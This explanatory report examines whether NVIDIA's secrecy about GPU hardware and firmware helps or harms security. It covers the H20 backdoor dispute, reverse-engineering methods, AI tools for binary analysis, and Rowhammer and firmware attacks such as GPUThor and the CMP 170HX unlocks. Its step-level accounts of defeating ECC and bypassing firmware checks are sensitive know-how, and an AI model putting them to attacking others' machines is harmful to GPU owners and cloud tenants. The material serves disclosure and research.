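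NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Chinese state media continued their criticism in August. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reported that Yuyuan Tantian said a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown". People's Daily wanted "convincing security proofs".

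In its August blog post, NVIDIA argued that a backdoor would be a bad idea but gave no technical evidence about the H20. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers found serious flaws. It also praised the response to Spectre and Meltdown, two CPU flaws. Supporters of openness could use the same examples, because in each case researchers outside the manufacturer found problems that its customers needed to know about.

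The accusers had the easier task, because one working example would have been enough. They could have published firmware code that disables an H20 on command, or shut one down remotely in front of independent engineers.

NVIDIA had to show that its H20 chips had no backdoor, which is much harder than showing that a chip has one. It could have let inspectors read the firmware's source code, compile it and check that the result matched the firmware on chips already sold. It could also have shown them the circuit designs, although they would still have had to check that the manufactured chips matched. An independent laboratory could have run H20s on an isolated network and recorded everything the chips sent. These checks would not have proved that there was no backdoor, but they would have left fewer places to hide one.

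A manual would be less useful for finding a backdoor, since a company that had planted one would be unlikely to document it. The argument from trust is therefore a stronger case for letting people inspect firmware and hardware than for publishing descriptions of them.

China later allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a different NVIDIA chip, according to a January 2026 Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Reuters described China as balancing its need for AI chips against the growth of its own industry, so the decision doesn't show that NVIDIA had satisfied the regulator about the H20.

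NVIDIA has since opened some related software. In December 2025 The Decoder covered a new NVIDIA tool that could verify where chips are, although NVIDIA presented it as a tool for monitoring GPU health in data centres. NVIDIA said in its announcement that installation would be optional for customers, that it would publish the source code of the part running on their machines for "transparency and auditability", and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology.

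The finished service, Fleet Intelligence, also checks firmware through attestation. According to NVIDIA, its own verification service compares each GPU's signed report with the values NVIDIA expects. This can reveal altered firmware, but it can't show a suspicious buyer that NVIDIA's original firmware is harmless. The check also doesn't work on Hopper chips such as the H20.

Some members of the US Congress want to make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to detect whether advanced chips have been smuggled. The version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) allows software, firmware, hardware or physical checks such as on-site audits. The bill's supporters point out in a fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act*, that its text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch.

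NVIDIA's industry association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account suggests that NVIDIA knows more than the public does about what its chips could be made to do, though it doesn't show that the H20 contained a tracker.

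On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip-export bills that committee members want to add to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). If Congress requires location checks and NVIDIA puts them in firmware, foreign buyers will have a stronger reason to ask what else that firmware does.

### What researchers ask for

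GPU researchers have asked for more openness for practical reasons. In *Decoding CUDA Binary* (2019), Hayes, Hua and colleagues complained that NVIDIA's closed platform makes research "more difficult and limited". They argued that openness lets the community find errors and security flaws before they spread.

They also wanted to build defences. Some of the same researchers had worked on tracking and protecting sensitive data as it moves through a GPU, and found that they had to understand the instruction set in detail. With better documentation, outsiders could write tools that protect users from flaws nobody has found yet. Anderson's model leaves out this benefit because it counts only the flaws that people find and fix.

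However, most of the benefits that Hayes and colleagues describe have little to do with security. They wanted better compilers, faster programs and more accurate simulators, and an instruction manual that left out caches and memory controllers would have met many of these needs. Researchers who study security features need information about other parts of the chip. Gu and colleagues, for example, found NVIDIA's confidential computing system "difficult to inspect" because it is proprietary and complex.

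### Four questions that divide the two sides

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and it comes down to four questions:

1. How much does missing documentation cost researchers? If a competent group loses only a few weeks, a manual would add little testing. If most groups give up or never start, it could add a great deal.
2. Does secrecy slow attackers as much as it slows researchers? Published attacks can show whether hidden details stopped anyone, though they can't show how many people tried and failed.
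3. Can buyers check a vendor's claims about isolation and confidential computing without knowing how the chip works? If they can't, they have to trust the vendor or pay someone with better access.
4. What does it mean that researchers have published so little about the security of custom AI chips such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium? These chips may be more secure than GPUs, or outsiders may simply have had less chance to examine them.

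## What missing documentation costs researchers

Researchers can learn a lot about an undocumented GPU by running small programs on it and timing them. This work takes skill and patience and sometimes leads to wrong conclusions. In 2026, AI tools made parts of it much easier for both researchers and attackers.

### How researchers study an undocumented GPU

Researchers usually begin with a structure they expect to find, such as a cache, since almost every processor has one. They write a microbenchmark, a small program whose timing reveals one property of the hardware, and run it many times while changing one parameter.

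Suppose a vendor hasn't published the size of a GPU's cache. A researcher writes a program that reads through an array again and again, with each read depending on the result of the last so that the GPU can't overlap them. If the array fits in the cache, every read after the first pass is fast. If the array is too big, the cache discards some of the data before the program comes back for it, and the GPU has to fetch it again from slower memory. The researcher tries several array sizes and gets these invented results, in cycles (ticks of the chip's clock):

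| Array size | Average time per read |
|---|---|
| 64 KB | 38 cycles |
| 96 KB | 38 cycles |
| 128 KB | 39 cycles |
| 136 KB | 95 cycles |
| 160 KB | 208 cycles |
| 192 KB | 210 cycles |

The read time barely changes up to 128 KB and then jumps, so the cache probably holds 128 KB. But a GPU also keeps a small store of recent address translations, which might have filled up at the same point. To check, the researcher could spread 96 KB of data over a much wider range of addresses. If the reads stay mostly fast, the limit is on the amount of data, as it would be for a cache. If they slow down, address translation is the better explanation.

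The researcher can now test this model on a new case. Two programs that each read an 80 KB array should slow each other down if they share the 128 KB cache, but not if each has its own. This is the most useful test for security, because a cache that two customers share can leak information between them.

### Working out how NVIDIA's cores run instructions

Huerta and Cruz used this method on NVIDIA GPU cores because they wanted a better simulator, a program that imitates a chip so that researchers can test design changes without building hardware. Many academic groups use a simulator called Accel-sim, whose model of a core goes back to NVIDIA's 2006 design. Its developers had added some newer features. But NVIDIA had published little about how its current GPUs schedule instructions or store the numbers those instructions work on, so those parts stayed outdated for everyone who built on the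 simulator.

To study a core, Huerta and Cruz put a few handwritten SASS instructions between two others that read the GPU's clock. In one test they varied the registers, the small storage cells that instructions take their values from. When two of the registers were odd-numbered, the sequence took five cycles. It took six when they replaced one with an even-numbered register, and seven when they replaced both. The times differed because odd and even registers are in separate banks, and reads from the same bank have to queue.

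The researchers decoded the control bits in a similar way, working from other people's unofficial notes. They set a bit as the notes described, ran the program, and checked how long it took and whether the answer was still right. This confirmed what the stall counter does. Memory reads take an unpredictable time, so the compiler can't specify a fixed wait for them. The researchers found that the GPU instead has six counters for each group of threads. A read adds one to a counter when it starts and subtracts one when its data arrives, and an instruction that needs the data waits until the counter is back at zero.

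The team then rebuilt the core model in Accel-sim and compared its predicted running times with those of real GPUs on 143 benchmarks:

| GPU | Generation | Average error, new model | Average error, Accel-sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | Ampere | 13.98% | 32.22% |
| RTX 3080 | Ampere | 17.15% | 27.95% |
| RTX 2080 Ti | Turing | 19.73% | 26.67% |

On the A6000, the new model's worst prediction was off by 62%, compared with 543% for the old one. The model also worked on Turing, the generation before Ampere, but reduced the average error there by only 7 percentage points instead of 18. Huerta and Cruz expect it to apply to other NVIDIA generations because the company's diagrams show few changes to the core, but someone would have to measure the memory delays again.

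The team found no model that fitted all its experiments, so it used one that fitted almost all of them. The team suspects that each core loads upcoming instructions into a simple buffer, and assumed a size of 16 entries because that gave the lowest average error, 13.98%. But the evidence for 16 is weak, because buffers of 8 and 32 entries gave similar errors of 14.67% and 14.35%.

Huerta and Cruz's model has another gap that would worry a security researcher more. It describes how a core chooses between groups of threads, but only for groups in the same block, a batch of threads that the GPU places together on one core. Huerta and Cruz hadn't found a reliable way to test groups from different blocks. Threads from different programs are always in different blocks, so the gap includes the case that matters most for isolation.

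### Finding memory rows without their addresses

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, one with its own memory. To disturb a row of memory, they had to find addresses in different rows of the same bank. On CPUs, researchers could work out the formula that assigns each address to a bank and row because privileged users can see physical addresses, the real locations of data in memory. NVIDIA's GPUs hide physical addresses even from privileged users.

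The University of Toronto team therefore inferred the layout from timing. A memory bank can have only one row open at a time, so reading from two rows in the same bank requires closing one and opening the other, which takes a little longer than reading from two different banks. The researchers could in principle sort addresses into banks by timing many pairs of them.

At first the timings overlapped too much to be useful. Pairs of addresses in the same bank took about 360 to 380 nanoseconds, while pairs in different banks took 320 to 370. The memory chips are spread around the GPU, and the team found that even a single read could take from 280 to 370 nanoseconds, depending on where the data was. Once the researchers compared only addresses with similar single-read times, the two kinds of pair separated clearly.

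This gave them a lookup table for each of the four banks they studied. They suspect NVIDIA's formula combines many bits of the address, but they couldn't confirm it without physical addresses. The tables were good enough for their purposes and stayed valid after they restarted the machine.

The researchers also had to measure how often the memory refreshed itself, and found signs of Target Row Refresh (TRR), an undocumented defence inside memory chips that refreshes rows at risk from Rowhammer. They turned off error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let memory correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. They then produced eight bit flips in an RTX A6000, with at least one in each of the four banks. One well-placed flip reduced the accuracy of an image-recognition model from 80% to less than 0.1%. The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA in January 2025, and the company confirmed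 it.

GPUHammer, a paper on Rowhammer attacks against GPU memory, found no bit flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080 and could not determine why. The memory in those GPUs might be harder to disturb, or it might have a better defence. The A100's memory also has built-in ECC, which could have corrected flips before anyone saw them. The explanation matters to A100 owners because a different access pattern might defeat one defence and not another. NVIDIA might not be free to provide it, since the defences are inside memory chips that it buys from other companies.

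### Time, equipment and repeated work

Lin and colleagues needed about 4 hours to map each bank and another 30 hours to test it for bit flips. If NVIDIA had published the mapping, the researchers would have saved about an eighth of that machine time. These figures don't include the time people spent designing the experiments and working out why the first measurements overlapped, which was probably the larger burden.

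Repeating the work is much faster than doing it the first time. According to the instructions Lin and colleagues released with their code, someone with one A6000 can map all four banks in about a day. A shortened version of the whole study, including the attacks on AI models, takes three and a half days. Most of the effort therefore falls on whoever goes first, and the published code helps attackers as much as it helps other researchers.

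Neither team needed much equipment. Huerta and Cruz measured five gaming and workstation cards, and Lin and colleagues used a workstation, a laptop and an A100 in the cloud. But some questions need more expensive hardware. For example, none of the cards Huerta and Cruz tested supports GPU confidential computing.

Researchers also have to redo much of this work for each new generation of chips. *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (2026) lists separate microbenchmark studies of Volta, Hopper and Blackwell, and notes that the files Accel-sim needs to describe a chip are often unavailable for the newest ones. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) is another such study. The 2026 paper also lists several studies of AMD's MI300A. AMD publishes an instruction-set manual for that family of chips, so researchers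 don't have to decode the instructions, but they still have to measure how the memory and computing units behave.

Instruction sets change about once per generation, and Hayes and colleagues called decoding them by hand "a slow and arduous process". Their 2019 tool automated most of it. It flips one bit in a known instruction, then runs NVIDIA's disassembler on the result to see which part of the instruction changed. After enough flips, it can identify which bits hold the operation, the registers and so on. The researchers used it on four GPU generations, from Fermi to Pascal.

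Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026) point out in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* that a new processor generation may contain undocumented changes that break a side-channel attack or force researchers to adapt it. Researchers who want to compare their results with older attacks often have to rewrite the code themselves because the original is missing or doesn't run.

The same survey checked 83 side-channel papers from 2014 to 2024 for 19 kinds of flaws in how they tested their attacks, and found an average of 5.72 per paper. Vendors aren't to blame for most of these. For example, researchers left out error rates or tested only in unrealistically quiet conditions. But when there is no manual, other researchers rely on such papers, so mistakes in them can spread.

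All these figures come from groups that finished and published their work, so they can't show how many others gave up or never tried. The long use of the 2006 design suggests that many never tried. Anyone could buy an NVIDIA card and measure its timing, and people had studied individual parts, yet Huerta and Cruz knew of no earlier work that had revealed the core design of a modern NVIDIA GPU and modelled it accurately. Their field is performance research, though, and security researchers may have chosen differently.

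### What the open kernel modules changed

NVIDIA's release of its kernel modules in 2022 clearly helped some later work, including Gu and colleagues' study of the chip's security processors.

The release helped the two studies described above much less. Three years later, Lin and colleagues still described physical addresses on NVIDIA GPUs as inaccessible and recovered the memory layout by timing alone. Huerta and Cruz were studying what happens inside a core, which a kernel driver's source code doesn't describe. The open modules are therefore most useful to people who study how the driver and firmware work together.

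It is hard to say whether GPU security research as a whole became faster. Research groups were also releasing more of their own code in those years, and AI tools were improving quickly.

### Automatic decoding of NVIDIA's instructions

Researchers have made the most progress in automating the study of SASS, and some of the best tools don't use AI agents. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra* (2026) presents F2Asm, which learns to turn readable SASS back into machine code.

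F2 is arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, in which 1 + 1 = 0. F2Asm treats each of the 128 bits in an instruction as the sum of certain bits from the readable version, plus a fixed 0 or 1. In symbols,

y = Ax + b

where x contains the bits of the readable version, such as those of a register number, and y is the machine instruction. Suppose that changing a register from R4 to R5 changes only bit 16 of the instruction. The binary forms of 4 and 5 differ only in their last digit, so bit 16 must depend on that digit. With enough examples of x and y, the program can solve for A and b.

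F2Asm reproduced 3.41 billion bytes of Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin code exactly. It also showed that five Blackwell variants encode common instructions the same way, so researchers don't have to start again for each one.

*Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* (2026) describes a method that extracts instruction encodings from a public text about SASS and checks them against NVIDIA's disassembler. The method produced 975 instruction forms for one Blackwell target and worked unchanged on four GPU generations, starting with Ampere.

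The lack of documentation for NVIDIA's instruction encoding therefore hinders researchers much less than it did in 2019. But these tools don't reveal how long an instruction takes, how a cache works or which memory row an address belongs to.

### AI agents on closed programs and firmware

AI agents can now take apart small closed programs as well as skilled people can. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine AI models two programs without their source code. In an earlier study, 48 people had analysed the same two programs, and the team scored both groups on the same seven points. These are the results for the ten best people on each program and for the three models that matched them:

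| | Score on first program (of 7) | Score on second program (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

The three models took about 11 minutes per program. The best people took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second.

The two programs were small, and the models worked by reading large amounts of code at once. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the type of program, would be too long to fit in full even in a model that can take in a million tokens (the pieces of text that language models process).

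*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 new programs, averaging about 17,000 lines each, so that no model could have seen them in training. Three of the programs were firmware for a locked-down microcontroller. The experts also protected many of the compiled versions against analysis, for example by scrambling the code.

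In the public-facing tests, GPT-5.6-Sol fully solved 31.5% of the cases and Claude-Fable-5.1 solved 26.9%. In an internal test with no spending limit and with cyber safeguards switched off, OpenAI's newer GPT-6-Astra found a correct solution within four attempts in 99.2% of cases, although picking out the correct attempt was still a problem. These scores come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the safeguards or the spending limit mattered.

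Scrambling the code still made the weaker models perform much worse. It cut GPT-5.6-Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6 and raised some models' cost per point by as much as 35 times. GPT-6-Astra kept most of its score, and its cost per point was only 1.5 times as high. Vendors that rely on scrambled code to keep people out can therefore expect it to protect them less as models improve.

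NVIDIA's firmware would probably be harder to study than the firmware in this test, which had only about 9,000 to 11,000 lines per program. The GSP files that NVIDIA added to Linux in one update totaled 62 MB. AI also can't read encrypted firmware without the key or make a chip accept altered firmware without a valid signature.

### AI agents on undocumented processors

Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ProcReverser*, come closest to automating the method that Huerta and Cruz used by hand. They asked AI agents to work out up to 26 properties of a processor, such as the size of its caches, from timing alone. One agent designs an experiment, another reviews it, a third writes the test program, a fourth diagnoses any failures, and a fifth interprets the measurements.

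The team could check the agents' answers for 16 of these properties on the XuanTie C910, a commercial processor. The agents were right in 81.3% of attempts, and they got 15 of the 16 right at least once in five tries. The C910's design is public, so the language model might have seen it in training. That is less of a concern in a second test, which used a simulated processor whose settings the researchers had changed and hidden. The agents were right 83% of the time there, and they detected the change when the team doubled the size of one hidden structure from 8 entries to 16. On a second commercial chip, the SiFive P550, the agents reported conclusions on 23 of the 26 properties.

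Each attempt used about 13 million tokens and ran around 23 test programs. The agents used GLM-5.3-Flash, which isn't one of the strongest models, so a stronger one might do better.

Timing measurements can mislead, as one example in the study shows. The agents had to find out whether the simulated processor used prefetching, which means loading data before a program requests it. Prefetching was switched off, but the agents concluded that the processor used it. They had found that reading memory in order took 6.91 cycles per block and reading it in a shuffled order took 15.78, a gap that prefetching would explain.

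The researchers then required the agents to name the competing explanations in advance and collect evidence to separate them. The agents therefore had to check a block of data that the program hadn't yet read. If the processor had been prefetching, that block should often have been in the cache, but it was there in only 3 of 200 trials after ordered reads and 2 of 200 after shuffled ones. The agents now gave the right answer. Across all the C910 tests, the requirement raised the share of correct attempts from 68.8% to 81.3%.

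Even with the rule, nearly one attempt in five was wrong. An undocumented chip has no published answers to compare against, so a researcher would still have to check each result. Lyu and colleagues also tested only CPUs that use RISC-V, an open instruction set. The same kind of experiment should work on a GPU, as Huerta and Cruz showed by hand, but a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, which gives the agents more ways to misread a measurement.

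### Whether AI helps attackers more

Researchers and attackers can use the same AI tools, and Anderson's model of testing gives a rough estimate of the effect. In the earlier example, secrecy slowed everyone outside NVIDIA fivefold, and an attacker needed 42,000 hours to find a remaining flaw. Suppose AI reduces that slowdown to twofold. The outsiders' 2,000 hours of testing then count as 1,000, and adding the 8,000 hours by NVIDIA's engineers gives 9,000. The attacker, still slowed twofold, needs twice that, or 18,000 hours.

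Publishing the documentation would still reduce the attacker's time to 10,000 hours if nobody did any more testing. To offset that, outsiders would now have to do 10,000 hours of testing instead of 2,000. Before AI, they would have needed 34,000. The twofold figure is an assumption, but any tool that helps people work without documentation reduces what a vendor gains by withholding it.

However, AI may help attackers more than researchers. NVIDIA's licence forbids users to decompile its software, and AI companies restrict what their public models will do in cybersecurity. Universities have to respect both limits, but a criminal can ignore the licence and use Kimi K3, which matched the best human analysts and which anyone can download and run. If AI cut the slowdown to twofold for attackers while researchers stayed at fivefold, the attacker in the example would need only 16,800 hours.

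This imbalance mostly affects the study of firmware and drivers. The licence doesn't appear to restrict timing tests, so researchers can use AI for microbenchmarks as freely as attackers can.

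## Has secrecy kept attackers out?

Anderson's argument depends on how much secrecy slows attackers compared with researchers, and nobody has measured that. Published attacks give a rough idea, because they show how long a product had been on sale before someone broke it, who broke it and what access they needed. Whether a manual would have changed the result is partly guesswork.

Most of these attacks come from researchers who warned the vendor first. But attackers were already using the flaws in Apple's and Qualcomm's chips when defenders discovered them.

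### From eight bit flips to control of the machine

GPUHammer, the 2025 Rowhammer attack on an RTX A6000, produced only eight bit flips in four memory banks. Hu, Brown and colleagues write in *GDDRHammer* (2026) that this led people to conclude that GDDR, the type of memory on most gaming and workstation cards, strongly resists Rowhammer. They tested 25 NVIDIA cards of the Ampere and Ada generations and found nearly every A6000 among them vulnerable. Their method caused an average of 129 flips per bank, compared with two in the earlier attack.

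Much of the gain came from hammering each target row from both sides, which required knowing which rows are physically next to each other. The memory chips don't arrange their rows in address order, so the researchers took cells that were easy to flip and hammered the surrounding rows one at a time to see which had an effect. Each of the weakest cells responded to exactly two rows, which were between one and seven places away in address order. Two-sided hammering still did worse than one-sided at first, because Target Row Refresh (TRR) detected it more reliably. It worked once the researchers had found the best moments within each refresh interval to access the important rows.

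More flips give an attacker a better chance of getting one in a useful place. The most valuable target is the page table, the GPU's record of which physical memory each program can reach. An ordinary program that flips the right bit there could edit its own page table, and then read and write all the memory on the GPU and the host computer. The attacker needed only a normal user account and a card with ECC off, which is the default.

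Two other groups presented page-table attacks, GeForge and GPUBreach, at the same conference in 2026. GDDRHammer and GeForge can take over the host only if it runs without an active IOMMU, the hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on. It exploits a previously unknown flaw in the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. The source code for that part of the driver is public, so the flaw may have been visible in it.

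Three groups reached the GPU page table within about a year of the first GPU bit flips. They weren't fully independent, since GPUHammer had shown them all where to start, but their timing suggests that rediscovery is likely once a line of attack becomes public. Rescorla's case against announcing flaws had assumed that two people rarely find the same one.

### The two hidden behaviours behind GPUThor

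In July 2025 NVIDIA recommended ECC as the defence against GPUHammer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a stronger attack could defeat ECC.

TRR can track only a limited number of rows, so an attacker hides the important rows among decoys. Earlier GPU attacks opened every row equally often, so most of the openings went to decoys. *GPUThor*'s figures imply that these attacks opened each important row about 17,000 times in the 32 milliseconds between refreshes. Even the weakest cells needed at least 12,300 to 15,800 openings to flip, depending on the card, so few cells flipped.

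The obvious improvement was to access the important row more often, but the GPU merges some repeated requests, so the memory opens the row only once for them. NVIDIA documents merging near the computing cores but gives too little detail about what happens in the memory controller. The researchers detected the merging by timing. A round of nine accesses to nine different rows took 484 nanoseconds. When they replaced some rows with repeats of another, the round took only 469 nanoseconds, which suggested that the GPU had merged some accesses. They then found a way to issue the requests that kept the time at 484 nanoseconds.

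The second undocumented behaviour was how often TRR acts. The memory gets a refresh command at least every 1.9 microseconds, and earlier researchers had assumed that TRR could act on each one. The Toronto team tried to reproduce a bit flip it could already trigger, using access patterns of different lengths. Patterns of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24 and 36 refresh intervals worked reliably, and longer ones didn't. All ten numbers divide 72, so the team inferred that TRR acts about once every 72 intervals.

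By combining the two findings, the researchers could open the important row about 110,000 times between refreshes. Their paper compares the results with earlier attacks:

| Attack | Card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
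| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

The GDDRHammer figure corresponds to about 95 flips per bank, lower than the 129 that Hu and colleagues report. By either figure, GPUThor increased the rate on the A6000 more than a hundredfold. The best attacks on the DDR4 memory used with CPUs reach about 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

ECC stopped working because the number of flips rose so much. ECC on these cards can correct one flip in each 16-byte block, so an attacker needs at least two in the same block. If n flips fall at random among N blocks, about n²/2N blocks will have two. An A6000 bank has about 8.4 million blocks. At 129 flips per bank, this gives about 0.001 such blocks per bank, or 0.4 on the entire 48 GB card. At GPUThor's 14,311 flips per bank, it gives about 12 per bank. The team counted 53 in four banks, or about 13 per bank.

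The researchers then turned on ECC in their A6000 and caused 94 errors that it detected but couldn't correct, about one per hour of hammering. Each error crashes the GPU, so an attacker could use them to disrupt other people's work. But the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after the error, and in that time a program could use the corrupted page table to take over a host whose IOMMU was off. The team also found one triple bit flip that ECC treated as a single error. The GPU didn't crash, and the attacker could take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

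The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack took over the host with ECC enabled on all four card models. But the team could test this only on the A6000, because it rented the other three from a cloud company that didn't let customers turn ECC on. The team found no bit flips on several other card types, including Ada-generation cards and the A30, which uses a different kind of memory, and couldn't tell why.

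The team told NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon about its findings on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked it to wait until 25 August to publish. The Next Web reported that NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August, the paper appeared on 25 August, and the exploit code was due on 15 November.

### What hidden details delayed

Request merging protected A6000 owners for a while, although NVIDIA presumably designed it for speed. GeForge was designed to access one row up to 13 times in three refresh intervals. It produced hardly more bit flips than GPUHammer, so Lin and colleagues think the GPU merged most of those accesses. Hu and colleagues also tried accessing some rows more often than others, but got more flips when they accessed all rows equally often.

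So an undocumented behaviour probably delayed two competent groups, but not for long. The Toronto team reported GPUThor to NVIDIA less than a year after GPUHammer became public.

Defenders also lost time. For 13 months, customers who followed NVIDIA's advice relied on ECC, which can slow AI workloads on an A6000 by up to 10%, according to GPUHammer (Lin et al.). The advice was reasonable at the flip rates known in 2025. But researchers had defeated ECC on CPU memory by 2019, and NVIDIA's engineers knew how their own memory controller merged requests, so they were better placed than anyone to ask how many flips a stronger attack might cause.

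The Toronto team might have skipped GPUHammer and built GPUThor first if NVIDIA had documented the merging and Samsung, which made the memory chips in the team's A6000, had documented TRR's timing. An attacker could have done the same. But with that documentation, anyone could also have compared how many times a program can open a row with how many times it must do so to flip a bit, and seen that ECC was a weak defence. Cloud companies could then have stopped sharing the affected cards between customers.

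### A mining card that became an A100

NVIDIA also uses closed firmware to stop people turning a cheap product into an expensive one. The CMP 170HX is a cryptocurrency-mining card, launched on 1 September 2021 according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*. It contains the GA100, the same chip as the A100 data-centre GPU, but NVIDIA cut its computing speed and let owners use only 8 or 10 GB of its memory. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack* lists the mining card at $2,500 and an A100 at $20,000.

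A small control processor called the Falcon helps enforce these limits. vbe0201's *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* explains that NVIDIA has used the Falcon in many devices, including its GPUs and the Nintendo Switch, and that some versions reserve certain functions for code with a valid signature. NVIDIA began replacing it with RISC-V processors in 2016, according to the description of the company's DEF CON talk *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (2025). But the GA100, released in 2020, still has Falcons.

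Outsiders had been studying the Falcon for years. In *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (2021), hexkyz and SciresM described at length how they exploited it, in a project that went back to 2018. In June 2026, Jon Pry of Arizona State University described a new attack in *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*.

King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) explains the flaw. A start-up program signed by NVIDIA copied data into the Falcon's memory without checking its length. Programs often detect this kind of overflow by placing a guard value in memory and comparing it with a reference copy. Here, oversized data could overwrite both with the same value, so the check passed. Pry could then run instructions with the Falcon's highest privileges. He needed control of the host machine, but he didn't need NVIDIA's signing key or have to open the card.

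The Falcon stops outsiders from reading its memory while it runs secure code. But that code runs without interruptions and behaves identically each time, so Pry got an exact picture of the memory by running the same program in a simulator he wrote.

Encryption also failed to stop outsiders from studying the firmware. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) describes a software attack that unlocked 64 GB on the same card. NVIDIA ships two encrypted versions of the firmware, one for production and one for testing. Krohn's group noticed a repeating pattern in the testing version and guessed its key, which was a simple rearrangement of a well-known constant. The group could then read the code, including a start-up program with an overflow flaw. Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to rely on a secret key, but only if outsiders can't guess it.

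Researchers still disagreed about what limited the card. King of Computer Media blamed fuses, one-time switches that NVIDIA sets in the factory. Krohn's group tried the card's firmware on an A100 engineering sample and concluded that the firmware was responsible. Both could be partly right if the fuses store some settings and the firmware enforces them.

Pry couldn't unlock everything. For example, he found no way to enable the faster versions of the card's connection to the host. King of Computer Media notes that he said he had found no way past these limits, but didn't claim that nobody could break them. Someone broke them five months later.

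In *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, Kate (2026), an engineer who publishes under her first name, describes how she disturbed the chip's power supply at start-up so that the chip misread its fuses. She could then set fuses that NVIDIA had locked. The attack needs physical access to the card. Antipov (2026), in *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA*, reports that finding a successful glitch takes one to 48 hours, and that all 80 GB of memory worked on nine of the ten 8 GB cards Kate examined. The title of Leong (2026), *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, suggests that the equipment was cheap.

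Kate's card was also 18% faster than a standard A100 in one benchmark, because she could turn on more computing units than NVIDIA enables in the A100. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the comparison rests on that benchmark alone.

A reviewer with the source code might well have spotted the missing length check, an ordinary programming mistake that NVIDIA could have fixed in new firmware. By contrast, a public list of the GA100's 16,384 fuses would mainly have helped people like Kate, because nobody can redesign the fuse circuit in a card that has already been sold.

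Kate identifies a mistake that an early reviewer might have caught. Blowing a fuse on the GA100 can remove restrictions as well as add them. She argues that it should only ever add them, because nobody can practically reverse a blown fuse. NVIDIA also had reason to worry about glitching, because researchers had already used it to bypass the boot security of another NVIDIA chip, found in Tesla and Mercedes-Benz cars.

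Kate told NVIDIA's security team before publishing, and said she went public because another researcher had independently found the same flaw. Her account of an independent discovery is better evidence of rediscovery than the page-table attacks are.

### A broken product limit or a danger to users

Unlocking a mining card costs NVIDIA money, but it doesn't expose anyone's data. The attacker owns the card and wants more from it. Counting this attack alongside GPUThor as a broken protection would make secrecy look worse for users than it is.

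Users could still suffer if, for instance, a dishonest seller passed off an unlocked card as more reliable than it is. King of Computer Media pointed out in August 2026 that nobody had independently tested the unlocked cards' long-term stability or memory error rates.

The more serious concern is GPU confidential computing, which treats the machine's owner as a possible attacker. According to King of Computer Media, Pry's paper warns that a similar firmware flaw could let a malicious host break its isolation. The GA100 predates this mode, so neither Pry's attack nor Kate's defeats it. But the attacks show that closed firmware and factory fuses can fail against someone who owns the card, which is the kind of attacker this mode has to withstand.

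### What spies and other attackers found

Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones, used hardware that Apple had never described publicly. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered the campaign in 2023 on its own employees' phones. The oldest infections it found dated from 2019.

The attack began with an invisible message that needed no action from the victim, then exploited several flaws in turn. Near the end, the attackers had to bypass a hardware protection that stops even a compromised operating system from changing critical memory. They did this by writing to undocumented control registers that Apple's own software didn't use. The chip accepted the data only with a checksum, calculated with a formula that Apple hadn't published.

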